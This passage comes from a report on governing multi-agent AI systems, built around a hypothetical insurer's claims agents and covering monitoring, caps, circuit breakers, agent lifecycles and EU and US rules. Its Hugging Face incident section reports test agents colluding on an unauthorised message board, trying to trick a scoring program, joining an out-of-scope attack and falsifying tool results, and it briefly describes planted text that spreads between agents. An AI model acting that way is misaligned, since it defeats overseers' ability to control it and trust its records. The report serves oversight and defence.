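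Alerts on new channels between agents work best when agents have few legitimate links. The insurer's triage agent should write only to the assessment agent, so any other link deserves attention. Alerts on volume are less reliable and produce more false alarms as the number of agents grows. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If a program checks each pair every hour and wrongly flags one check in a thousand, it raises about 4.6 false alarms a day (190 × 24 × 0.001). With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs and about 119 false alarms a day, too many for people to keep reviewing. Checking the group's total volume first, and individual pairs only when the total looks unusual, reduces false alarms.

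Alerts can also trigger when the same passage appears in many agents' inputs. In an attack that Reid and colleagues call cascading infection, planted text instructs each agent that reads it to pass it on. Each recipient sees only a small oddity, but monitoring the whole group shows the text spreading. They cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. At the insurer, standard letters would set off this alert every day unless the program had a list of them.

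#### Caps

A cap of 20 running sub-agents would have prevented the loop at the weather service. Four of the 24 claims would have waited ten minutes, and the orchestrator would have had no late sub-agents to duplicate. The insurer should base the cap on the capacity of the most limited service the agents share, after reserving part of that capacity for other agents that use it. If the customer chat agents need 20 of the 100 requests a minute, the assessment sub-agents can have 80, enough for 16 of them.

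A spending cap on the agents' running costs reacts more slowly to this kind of loop. If each sub-agent costs 10 cents a minute, the bill is $2.40 a minute at the start and $4.80 after the first doubling, so a cap of $5 a minute stops only the second doubling. But the cap catches problems that a count of agents misses, such as three agents sending one another longer and longer messages all night.

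#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a program that cuts a connection when a measurement passes a threshold. Suppose the insurer's breaker stops the orchestrator from starting sub-agents when the weather service refuses more than 30% of requests. The service refuses 17% at the start of the Saturday loop and 58% after the first doubling, so the breaker trips with 48 sub-agents running. The original 24 finish 14 minutes later. After a set time, the breaker can allow one new sub-agent and check the refusal rate before allowing more.

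Reid and colleagues suggest graded responses, from limiting the rate of actions to pausing the whole system. They also advise hiding the trigger conditions from participants so that agents don't learn to stay just below them.

Cutting a link can cause new problems. If the breaker blocked the weather service completely, the sub-agents might turn to web searches and use less reliable information. The insurer has to decide beforehand what the agents do without the link, and the safest choice here is probably to hold the claims for a handler.

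How often a breaker trips wrongly depends on what it measures. The share of confirmed claims jumped when the faulty update led the triage agent to record every power cut as confirmed, but a real storm would raise that share too. A breaker that counts only confirmed claims from districts with no entry on the electricity network's outage list would be much less affected by a storm and would still trip on the faulty update.

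Some feedback loops run between companies. If customers' agents all switch to the cheapest insurer, that insurer may raise its price, and the agents then switch again. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace impose delays and circuit breakers, because no seller sees the whole pattern. Each insurer can still limit how often its own pricing agent changes prices.

### Testing the whole system

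Reid and colleagues advise starting in a sandbox with few agents and a small action space, then adding agents and tools as confidence grows. For the claims system, such a test could run as follows:

1. Staff set up one agent of each kind, with the same models, instructions and permissions as the live system but no route to real money.
2. They raise the number of claims in steps, past the worst storm on record. In the weather example, the failure appears only at the 21st claim.
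3. At each size, they inject faults at the handoffs. They delay one, deliver another twice, remove a sub-agent halfway through its work, and change the cause of loss in a third handoff from "unknown" to "power cut".
4. They record whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or amplifies it. For the altered cause, they count how many later records repeat it and how many payments depend on it.
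5. They repeat the failed runs with one agent doing all the work, which is the comparison that Yang and colleagues call for.
6. They replay the records of a past storm without any faults and count how many alerts and breakers go off. This gives the insurer a false-alarm rate before customers bear the cost.

The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test needs many runs. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, 20 runs will miss it about two times in three (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Staff need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

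Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between these simplified tests and what happens after deployment. Over time, agents adapt to one another and the links between them change. The insurer's test also won't represent its customers' own agents unless staff build imitations of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

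METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the test's scoring program, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

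Several of METR's findings concern behaviour that a test of one agent cannot show. The board had more than 50 agents within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although they described it as out of scope in their recorded reasoning. METR found it difficult to judge how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

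#### Signals before the alarm

The dates come from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected and handled the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Signal available | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left notes for one another in a shared internal service. An internal team saw this, and forbidden internet access, around 26 May | The significance had still not reached the leaders of incident response in early July |
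| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Sustained heavy activity made the shared service unavailable | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, and messages peaked on 11 July as the attack grew | OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was under way |
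| 19–20 July | A security tool reported unusual use of internal identities | Staff stopped the tests and connected them with the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

People at OpenAI therefore saw a new channel between agents about six weeks before the attack, and an unusual volume of activity one week before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The signals look clearer now than they did then, since the table leaves out any harmless alerts the same staff were handling in those weeks. Even so, responders on 27 June knew that agents in separate runs were communicating, which the test's design did not allow.

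OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An alert based on message volume would have shown nothing unusual during that run, so a monitor also has to examine what the agents send.

Monitors need records that the group of agents can't change. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications were all small in scale, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records or different runs.

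#### A deadline for deciding

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work, whereas on 27 June the run continued. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

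The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it already knew the details of the incident when it made that estimate, and it gave no false-alarm rate. The rate matters because every doubtful alarm now stops work. A paused experiment can usually wait, but if the insurer paused work for every alert on a stormy weekend, families would wait for money because many claims had arrived at once. The insurer could instead pause work automatically only when agents open new channels to each other, which a storm gives them no reason to do, and respond to high claim volume by slowing payments until a handler has checked.

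## Creating, changing and retiring agents

The maps, caps and alerts in the previous section cover only the agents that the insurer knows about, and they rely on descriptions that may be a year out of date. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management. It warns that an organisation can lose track of where its agents came from, and that older and newer agents may not work together.

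To prevent this, the insurer has to manage each agent from the first request until its last credential is withdrawn. A generative system needs little of this work. The insurer lists the drafting assistant, names an owner, retests it when the supplier changes the model, and eventually decides what to do with the stored prompts. For a single agent, the insurer also has to withdraw credentials and settle unfinished tasks. In a multi-agent system, agents send work to other agents and may start copies of them, so changing one agent can break another.

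### Creating an agent

The insurer could create its payment agent as follows:

1. A claims manager requests an agent that pays small approved claims, and explains why an ordinary program wouldn't do. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents. The choice is close here, because checking an approval and calling one payment tool is nearly a fixed procedure. The manager's reason is that some approvals need interpretation, such as "pay for the food now and hold the rest until the receipt arrives".
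2. Somebody outside her team approves a written purpose: "Pay approved home claims of up to $500 into the account on the policy file." A vaguer purpose, such as "support the claims team", would make almost any later permission look necessary.
3. The insurer names an owner, who answers for the agent's configuration and behaviour, and a deputy.
4. Staff add the agent to the registry, the insurer's list of its agents. The entry gives the owner, purpose, model and prompt versions, tools, permissions, the agents it exchanges work with, and the next review date.
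5. The identity system issues an identity, which it refuses to do for an agent without a registry entry. At first the identity works only in the test environment.
6. Staff test whether the agent does its job. They separately test whether its limits hold, by trying actions that should fail.
7. The agent begins with real payments of up to $100 in one district. The insurer widens these limits when the agent meets targets set beforehand.

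Several people can share the third step. In IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents, the use case owner confirms the business need for the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the agents maintains them.

The tests in the sixth step must include indirect requests as well as direct ones, because a limit that blocks a plain request may fail against a roundabout one. IMDA describes a test at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose agents use internal data to answer staff questions. The consultancy Knovel logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and held long conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user limited to property data asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel compared the answers with those that authorised accounts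 received, which can reveal that a seemingly vague reply leaked data.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) offers a model for the last step. In October 2025 it released two coding agents only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems, and barred the agents from connecting to MCP servers. During this phase it built central logging and a way to reach approved servers from a sandbox. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case in 2026, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech also learned that its controls could be too awkward, so it dropped a requirement for complex local set-ups and let users choose sandboxes in which an agent can run some commands without constant approval. The case study gives no failure rates, so it can't show how much harm the phased release prevented.

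Targets for widening the release need to be tested on enough cases. If the payment agent makes 500 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a common approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 10,000 payments a year, that would be about 60 errors.

### Agents that other agents create

These seven steps might take two weeks, but the insurer's orchestrator starts its sub-agents within seconds of a storm. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will skip registration or run agents outside the controls to avoid the delay. The insurer can instead have people approve a template and let software create agents from it.

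| Field | Template for a food-claim assessor |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess one food claim |
| Owner | Claims operations manager |
| Agent that may start it | The storm orchestrator |
| Model and prompt | Fixed versions that staff have tested together |
| Permissions | Read one customer's policy; approve up to $300 from the orchestrator's shared balance |
| Copies running at once | 16 |
| Longest lifetime | 30 minutes |
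| May start other agents | No |

When a claim arrives, the orchestrator requests an agent, specifying the template and the claim. The identity system checks that this orchestrator may use the template and that fewer than 16 copies are running. It then gives the new agent its own identity, records which agent started it and for which task, and issues permissions within the limits of both the template and the orchestrator. When the task ends or 30 minutes pass, the credential expires and the registry automatically marks the copy as closed.

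A credential can also expire after a set number of uses. An agent that assesses one claim needs to record only one approval, so the claims system can refuse a second. This limits a fast agent better than an expiry time does, since the agent can make thousands of calls in 30 minutes.

Booth and colleagues asked the public whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. A template allows both, with a lasting record for the type of agent and a short-lived one for each copy. With one copy per claim and 100 claims a day, the insurer would create 36,500 copies a year. The registry can list just the templates and the copies now running, with finished copies recorded only in the traces.

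Every agent created from a template also inherits its mistakes. If an engineer wrongly adds access to medical reports, all 16 assessors will have it in the next storm, so a change to a template needs at least as much review as a change to a permanent agent. The orchestrator can also assign a sub-agent work outside the approved purpose, and only the sub-agent's permissions limit what it then does. If the orchestrator requests a kind of agent that has no template, the identity system should refuse the request and record it for the owner. If the orchestrator could write its own templates, no person would decide what kinds of agents it can create.

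### Finding agents that nobody registered

Agents go unregistered for ordinary reasons. A handler connects an assistant to her mailbox with her own login, a supplier adds an agent to software the insurer already uses, or an engineer copies the payment agent for a test and leaves the copy running.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking in several places and comparing the results. Code shows which agents somebody has written, deployment records show which programs run, and the identity system shows which credentials exist. The comparison is useful because it shows where these sources disagree.

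| In the code | Running | Holds a credential | Likely explanation | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Somebody wrote an agent and never used it | Nothing urgent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, but no registry entry | A team skipped registration | Finds the team and registers the agent |
| No | Yes | Yes | A supplier's agent, or a copy of an old one | Restricts it until somebody can explain it |
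| No | No | Yes | An orphaned credential, left behind by an agent that has gone | Confirms that nothing uses it, then revokes it |

They similarly see no governance problem in an agent that exists only in code, but a large one in a running program whose credential appears in no code. They have built and tested a scanner that compares the code with what is running, but no part of their live system uses it yet. Their policy engine records attempts at undefined actions, but only by agents that already send it their requests.

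None of these sources reliably shows an agent that runs on a handler's laptop under her own account. The insurer can look for traffic to AI companies, subscriptions in expense claims, or an account that opens 300 files at three in the morning. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a chat window with no tools or a late backup, so someone has to ask the employee.

Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many agents remain hidden. Suppose a search of the code finds 40 agents and a search of credentials finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The credential search found half of the agents on the code list, so it probably found about half of all agents.

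estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The insurer has found 50 different agents, which leaves an estimated ten or so still to be found. The estimate assumes that the two searches miss agents independently. Both probably miss agents on personal accounts, so the real number is likely to be higher.

If the insurer shuts down every agent it finds, employees will hide the next one. It could instead give employees 30 days to register an agent without penalty, and cut access the same day only if the agent can move money or read medical reports. Registration also has to be quick for harmless agents, because employees will register more of them through a ten-minute form than through a committee that meets once a month.

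### Changes that should trigger a new test

Oswal and Cadeddu count tool descriptions among an agent's components, along with the model and the prompt, because the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call. A supplier can therefore change what an agent does by rewriting a description, without changing any code or the version number. Oswal and Cadeddu add that ordinary software for checking components doesn't check these descriptions.

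| Change | What could go wrong with the payment agent | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A tool that opens receipts brings in text from strangers | Whether planted text can affect a payment |
| Wider data access | The agent copies a medical detail into a payment note | Which people and agents can see its output |
| A new model version | The model interprets the same approval differently | The full set of test claims, several times |
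| An edited prompt | A new sentence about speed leads to fewer questions to handlers | The full set, especially unclear approvals |
| A new agent to work with | A repair firm's agent sends amounts that include tax | Handoffs in both directions, with deliberate faults |
| A changed tool or description | The bank's tool now expects cents, so $180 becomes $1.80 | Every type of tool call |
| New rules or documents | The agent applies last year's excess | Claims that the new rules decide differently |

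The last row can matter before an agent goes live. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, built agents that fill in security questionnaires from a client's documents. Early versions gave inaccurate answers because the files included expired policies and old questionnaires that relied on them. Cyber Sierra added version numbers and expiry dates to the documents and used these to select only current ones, so the model no longer had to identify outdated documents.

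IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review, including technical changes, a new business context, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

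The prompt is the weak point in this scheme because a one-line edit, such as deleting "if the approval is unclear, ask a handler", can remove a safeguard. The insurer's automated tests need little staff time, so it could run them after every edit. Staff would then review any edit that concerns money, permissions or when the agent should ask for help.

A supplier may replace a model with a newer version under the same name without notice. The insurer can ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and can test the agent every night on 50 old claims with known answers. If the agent normally gets 48 or 49 right and one night gets 42, somebody should find out what changed before the next day's payments start.

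Changes should also be made one at a time. If the insurer replaces the model and rewrites the prompt on the same day and errors rise, the tests can't show which change to reverse. A single team therefore needs to control the timing. At PwC Singapore, the team that built the agents monitors model changes and manages updates, so that users don't have to.

### Raising the payment limit

After six months, the claims manager asks to raise the payment agent's limit from $500 to $1,000. About 200 claims a month fall between the two amounts, and a handler spends 15 minutes on each. The change would save 50 hours a month, worth $2,000 at $40 an hour.

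Staff replay last year's 2,400 claims of that size through the assessment and payment agents, which cannot make real payments during the test. Where the agents and the handlers disagree, an experienced assessor decides who was right, since the handlers made mistakes too. The agents would have paid 4% of the claims wrongly, compared with 1% for the handlers. The average claim is $700.

extra loss per month = 200 × (4% − 1%) × $700 = $4,200

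The higher limit would lose more than twice what it saves. A test on 50 claims could easily have failed to show this, because there would have been about two wrong payments by the agents compared with zero or one by the handlers.

The assessor notices that nearly all the extra errors are in claims without a receipt. On the 120 claims a month with receipts, agents and handlers both have an error rate of about 1%. The insurer therefore raises the limit only for claims with a receipt, which saves 30 hours a month.

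The old $500 limit is set in the policy engine, the payment agent's token and the assessment agent's approval authority, which is more places than the manager expected. If the team changes only the policy engine, the token will still block an $800 payment, and an engineer in a hurry might respond by issuing a token with no maximum. Five large payments can also now use up the $5,000 hourly cap. The insurer keeps the cap for a trial period and accepts that some customers will wait after a storm.

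The manager who asked for the change benefits from it, so the finance department decides, and approves it for 60 days. Oswal and Cadeddu give every definition of an action a permanent version number, and each log entry refers to the version in force at the time. If the company does the same, an investigator who finds an $800 payment next year can check whether the rules allowed it when it was made. During the trial, the agents pay 240 claims under the new limit and get three wrong, which is close to the predicted rate, and finance extends the approval for a year.

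### How permissions accumulate

The payment agent starts with one tool. In January, during a storm, the claims team lets it write to customers about delays. In April, a pilot project gives it access to repair invoices. In August, an engineer tracing a fault gives it access to the customer address list. Each request has a good reason, but nobody withdraws the permissions afterwards, because leaving an unused permission in place usually causes no trouble and removing it might.

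By September, the agent can read documents from strangers, look up any customer's address and send letters. An instruction hidden in an invoice could lead it to send one customer's details to another. No single request would have looked dangerous, so a reviewer has to consider the requests together. Booth and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the related question of how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of the data an agent can combine when it gains new tools.

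Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* describes the same pattern across whole organisations, where people create agents but rarely retire them and nobody reviews their permissions. Microsoft sells products that address this problem, so its sense of urgency warrants some caution, but the mechanism is plausible regardless.

A temporary permission with an expiry date ends without anyone having to remove it. Suppose the insurer has 40 agents and each receives one temporary permission a quarter. If nobody removes any, the agents hold 320 after two years (40 × 8 quarters). If each permission expires after 90 days, they hold about 40 at any time.

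Permanent permissions need periodic re-approval. The owner should see each permission listed with the agent's approved purpose and the date the agent last used that permission, and choose which permissions to keep. A single "renew all" button would encourage the approval habits described in the section on human review. Reviewing 40 agents four times a year at ten minutes each takes about 27 hours a year. The insurer could reduce that by reviewing agents that handle money every quarter and the others once a year.

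The insurer also has to decide what happens when the owner doesn't respond. Letting the permission lapse is safer for data, but customers may go unpaid because the owner is on holiday. Reminding the deputy helps, as does setting the permission to expire on a weekday morning, when staff can deal with a mistake.

### Retiring an agent

A year later, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the model behind payment agent 3. The insurer builds payment agent 4 on another model and takes it through the steps for a new agent, because the old model's passing results are weak evidence of how the new one will perform. For two weeks, agent 4 processes copies of real claims without paying them, and staff compare its decisions with agent 3's.

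The insurer may also need to retire an agent because its purpose has ended, it has failed a review, or nobody uses it. If an agent has been idle for a long time, the insurer should first ask its owner why. An agent that prepares annual tax statements is idle for eleven months, so its registry entry should include when the insurer next expects it to run. When an owner leaves, customers still need their payments, so the insurer should assign a new owner and review the agent at once. If nobody will take it on, the insurer should retire it. Otherwise it becomes an orphaned agent, which still runs or holds credentials but has nobody responsible for it.

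In an emergency, the insurer revokes access early. A planned retirement lets the agent finish its work first:

1. The claims queue stops sending new work to agent 3 and sends it to agent 4. Each claim goes to only one of them, so that they can't both pay it.
2. Agent 3 finishes or hands over its open tasks. It has 31, and completes 26. The other five are waiting for a handler and move to agent 4 with their payment history. For one of these the bank never confirmed a payment, so staff ask the bank before the claim moves.
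3. The identity system disables agent 3's identity and revokes its credentials. Staff also cancel the keys that outside services issued, such as one for the weather service, which the insurer's own identity system can't withdraw.
4. Staff remove agent 3 from other agents' lists, the policy engine's rules and any partner's records. The insurer never uses its identifier again, because a forgotten rule could otherwise give a new agent the old one's permissions.
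5. The owner decides what happens to the agent's memory. Agent 4 receives only facts that staff have checked, such as a list of public holidays at the bank. Passing on the whole memory could carry over customers' bank details, old mistakes and planted instructions. Staff also look at shared files that agent 3 wrote and other agents still read.
6. The insurer keeps the logs, together with the prompt, the rules and the model version that explain them. The registry entry stays too, marked "retired", so that an old payment still leads to a name and an owner.
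7. Staff check that no calls continue. Agent 3 ran a reconciliation job at each month's end, so they watch for 35 days.

Agents are often only partly retired. Rencore, a governance software vendor, checks for what it calls half-decommissioned agents on Microsoft's platform. In these cases, an administrator has turned off the agent's user account, including its mailbox and chat presence, but left its identity enabled. The agent looks gone to colleagues, but it can still obtain tokens and act.

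A lack of log entries in the last step is weak evidence, because a broken log also records nothing. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a program in their own system that was supposed to verify records but verified none for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The insurer can avoid relying on a broken log by deliberately trying agent 3's old credential. The payment service should refuse it, and the refusal should appear in the log.

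The insurer should switch from agent 3 to agent 4 at least a month before the supplier withdraws the old model, which agent 3 needs to run. It can then re-enable agent 3 if agent 4 fails in its first week. Once the old model is withdrawn, the insurer will have to fall back on its handlers. IMDA warns that staff can lose the ability to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over, so a few handlers should keep paying some claims themselves.

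### What Microsoft's product does at each step

IMDA names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard as examples of company identity systems that now cover agents. Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, has templates for agents called blueprints. It divides responsibility for an agent between a technical owner, who manages its set-up and credentials, and a business sponsor, who decides its purpose, access and retention.

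Some of the newest features appear in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that summarises changes to Microsoft's documentation. The table describes what the vendor offers and doesn't include any independent test of how well the features work.

| Step | What the product does | Source | What remains for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The person creating a blueprint sets its owner and sponsor | Microsoft, documentation | Approving the purpose and testing the agent |
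| Run-time creation | A new agent identity starts with limited permissions from its blueprint | Microsoft, documentation | Reviewing the blueprint |
| Discovery | A registry shows agents built on Microsoft's platforms and by its partners and other developers | Microsoft, product blog | Finding agents that never reached the registry |
| Expiring access | The sponsor receives a notice before access ends, and the access lapses if the sponsor does nothing | Microsoft, documentation | Giving permissions an end date |
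| Re-approval | Policies can require periodic reconfirmation (preview) | Entra Diff, summary | Judging whether the agent still needs its access |
| Disuse | An optional policy sends a notice after 60 idle days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455 (preview) | Entra Diff, summary | Exempting agents that run once a year |
| Departed sponsor | Sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager | Microsoft, documentation | Making sure the manager understands the agent |
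| Retirement | An administrator disables one identity or a whole blueprint | Microsoft, documentation | Open tasks, memory, other agents' lists and outside keys |

In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that organisations were still doing periodic reviews of their agents by hand and that Microsoft planned to automate more of the work.

When a sponsor leaves, the automatic transfer to their manager guarantees that the agent still has a named sponsor, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. If three employees who each sponsored eight agents leave in a year, their manager becomes responsible for 24. Microsoft recommends a new review whenever ownership changes, and the insurer should make this compulsory. Entra Diff reports that sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, so a new sponsor who disables one by mistake needs technical help to restore it.

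The insurer's control depends on several settings. Entra Diff reports that an administrator can let any user in the organisation create blueprints. This makes creation easy but weakens the approval step. Microsoft explains that agents in the same project in Foundry, its platform for building agents, share one identity until somebody publishes them. During development, the insurer therefore couldn't tell from the identity alone which of three draft agents had opened a file. Agents also appear in the registry only once they have identities. Microsoft advises customers to register every agent, including those built elsewhere, but its own Copilot Studio agents that lacked these identities began moving to them automatically only in September 2026.

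Microsoft claims that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". The insurer should test this with a harmless agent halfway through a task, because the effect depends on each service checking for revocation. Entra Diff notes that disabling a blueprint everywhere can also break agents in other organisations that use it.

Entra Diff reports that an access policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra then evaluates the user. If the insurer blocks its agents with such a policy instead of disabling them, the policy could stop the payment agent, which acts under its own authority, but the drafting assistant could still open files for a handler.

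Staff can use the sign-in logs to check that calls have ended. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains how to filter these logs by type of agent. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and other Microsoft data, are harder to use because, according to Microsoft, they record agents as ordinary applications or users. Staff have to match the entries against the sign-in logs to see which calls came from an agent.

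## What laws and standards require

The insurer has chosen each of its controls so far to protect its customers and its money. The law would require some of them if the insurer's systems fell within its scope. Standards and government frameworks recommend others, but an organisation has to follow these recommendations only when a contract, a regulator or a certification scheme requires it.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

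The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024. Its most demanding duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and it divides those duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or commissions one, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. An insurer that builds an agent for its own claims department is both a provider and a deployer.

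| Article | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely |
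| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs |

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months can be too short to trace a slow fault. In the earlier example of food estimates that rise 1% a week, the typical payment grows from $180 to about $233 in six months, and an investigator who started after a year might find no record of how the rise began.

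For most systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act states the purpose of logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain, so it doesn't mention tool calls or handoffs. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't limit how many requests one reviewer may handle. A reviewer who approves 60 payments an hour and misses most of the bad ones could still satisfy the wording of Article 26 if she has the training and the power to refuse payments. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

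### Would the Act cover the insurer?

None of these duties depends on whether a system is an agent. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

Suppose the insurer sells its home policies in the EU. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that the insurance entry in Annex III does not cover car or home insurance. The insurer's three claims agents are therefore not high-risk, although they pay customers without anyone reading the file. A simple scoring program that sets life insurance premiums would be high-risk, even without a loop or tools. Small changes in how the insurer uses AI can change whether its systems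 are high-risk.

| What the insurer does | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays food claims on home policies | No | The entry covers only life and health insurance |
| Has an agent price personal accident cover | Yes | Accident and sickness cover count as health insurance |
| Adds a fraud agent to home claims | No | Annex III has no entry for it |
| Adds a fraud check to a system that prices health cover | Yes | The check escapes only if it is a distinct system in its own right |
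| Uses AI to score its handlers' reviews for their appraisals | Yes | Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Has an agent settle health claims | Unclear | The draft can be read either way |

The fifth row affects the insurer's own oversight, including the measures suggested earlier of planting errors to test reviewers and tracking how often they override the agents. A spreadsheet that counts the results is probably not an AI system, but a model that uses those records to rate each handler could be subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

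The draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to "deliver" insurance services. Elsewhere it describes access to insurance in terms of the steps that lead to a policy being concluded, refused, revoked or changed. An agent that handles health claims might therefore fall outside the entry if it pays a physiotherapy bill on fixed terms, but would seem to be covered if it uses the customer's risk profile to limit her cover.

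A listed use can also avoid high-risk classification if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that summarises an interview with someone applying for public benefits. It qualifies because the case handler was present and can check the summary. That reason would not apply if the tool passed its summary to another agent.

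An agent's supplier and its buyer can both have legal duties. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An insurer that sets up a general office agent to price life insurance becomes the provider. The original supplier must then share technical documents and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly told customers not to adapt the system in this way.

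The European Commission has issued these guidelines only as drafts for consultation, and even if they were final, the courts would have final authority over how to interpret the Act. The insurer also has some duties under the Act whatever the classification. Since August 2026, the provider of a chat agent has had to ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which had been to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

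### The later dates

Those amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to assess systems.

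| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to a system already in use before they take effect for it only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the insurer put an agent for pricing accident cover into service in November 2027, the agent would be exempt at first. The length of the exemption is hard to predict, because suppliers often replace models and the amendment doesn't settle whether a new model or an edited prompt is a significant design change.

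The Omnibus also lists "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Generative systems have their own code, while agentic AI shares one with other emerging technologies. The codes determine which systems a body may assess and add no duties for anyone who runs an agent.

### NIST's overlays

US federal law has no general equivalent of these duties. Federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems, and private firms may use it voluntarily. An overlay adapts selected controls from the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST tells organisations to take as many or as few of the AI overlays' suggestions as apply to them.

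On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so both names are still in use.

The project page lists five use cases: generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for developers. On the day of the renaming, it offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no published overlay or full draft of one. An organisation that wants NIST's controls for a chatbot, an agent or a group of agents therefore has nothing to adopt yet.

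In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. The generative overlay follows, then the developer overlay. The last volume, IR 8605D, covers both single agents and multi-agent systems, although the project page treats them as separate cases. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

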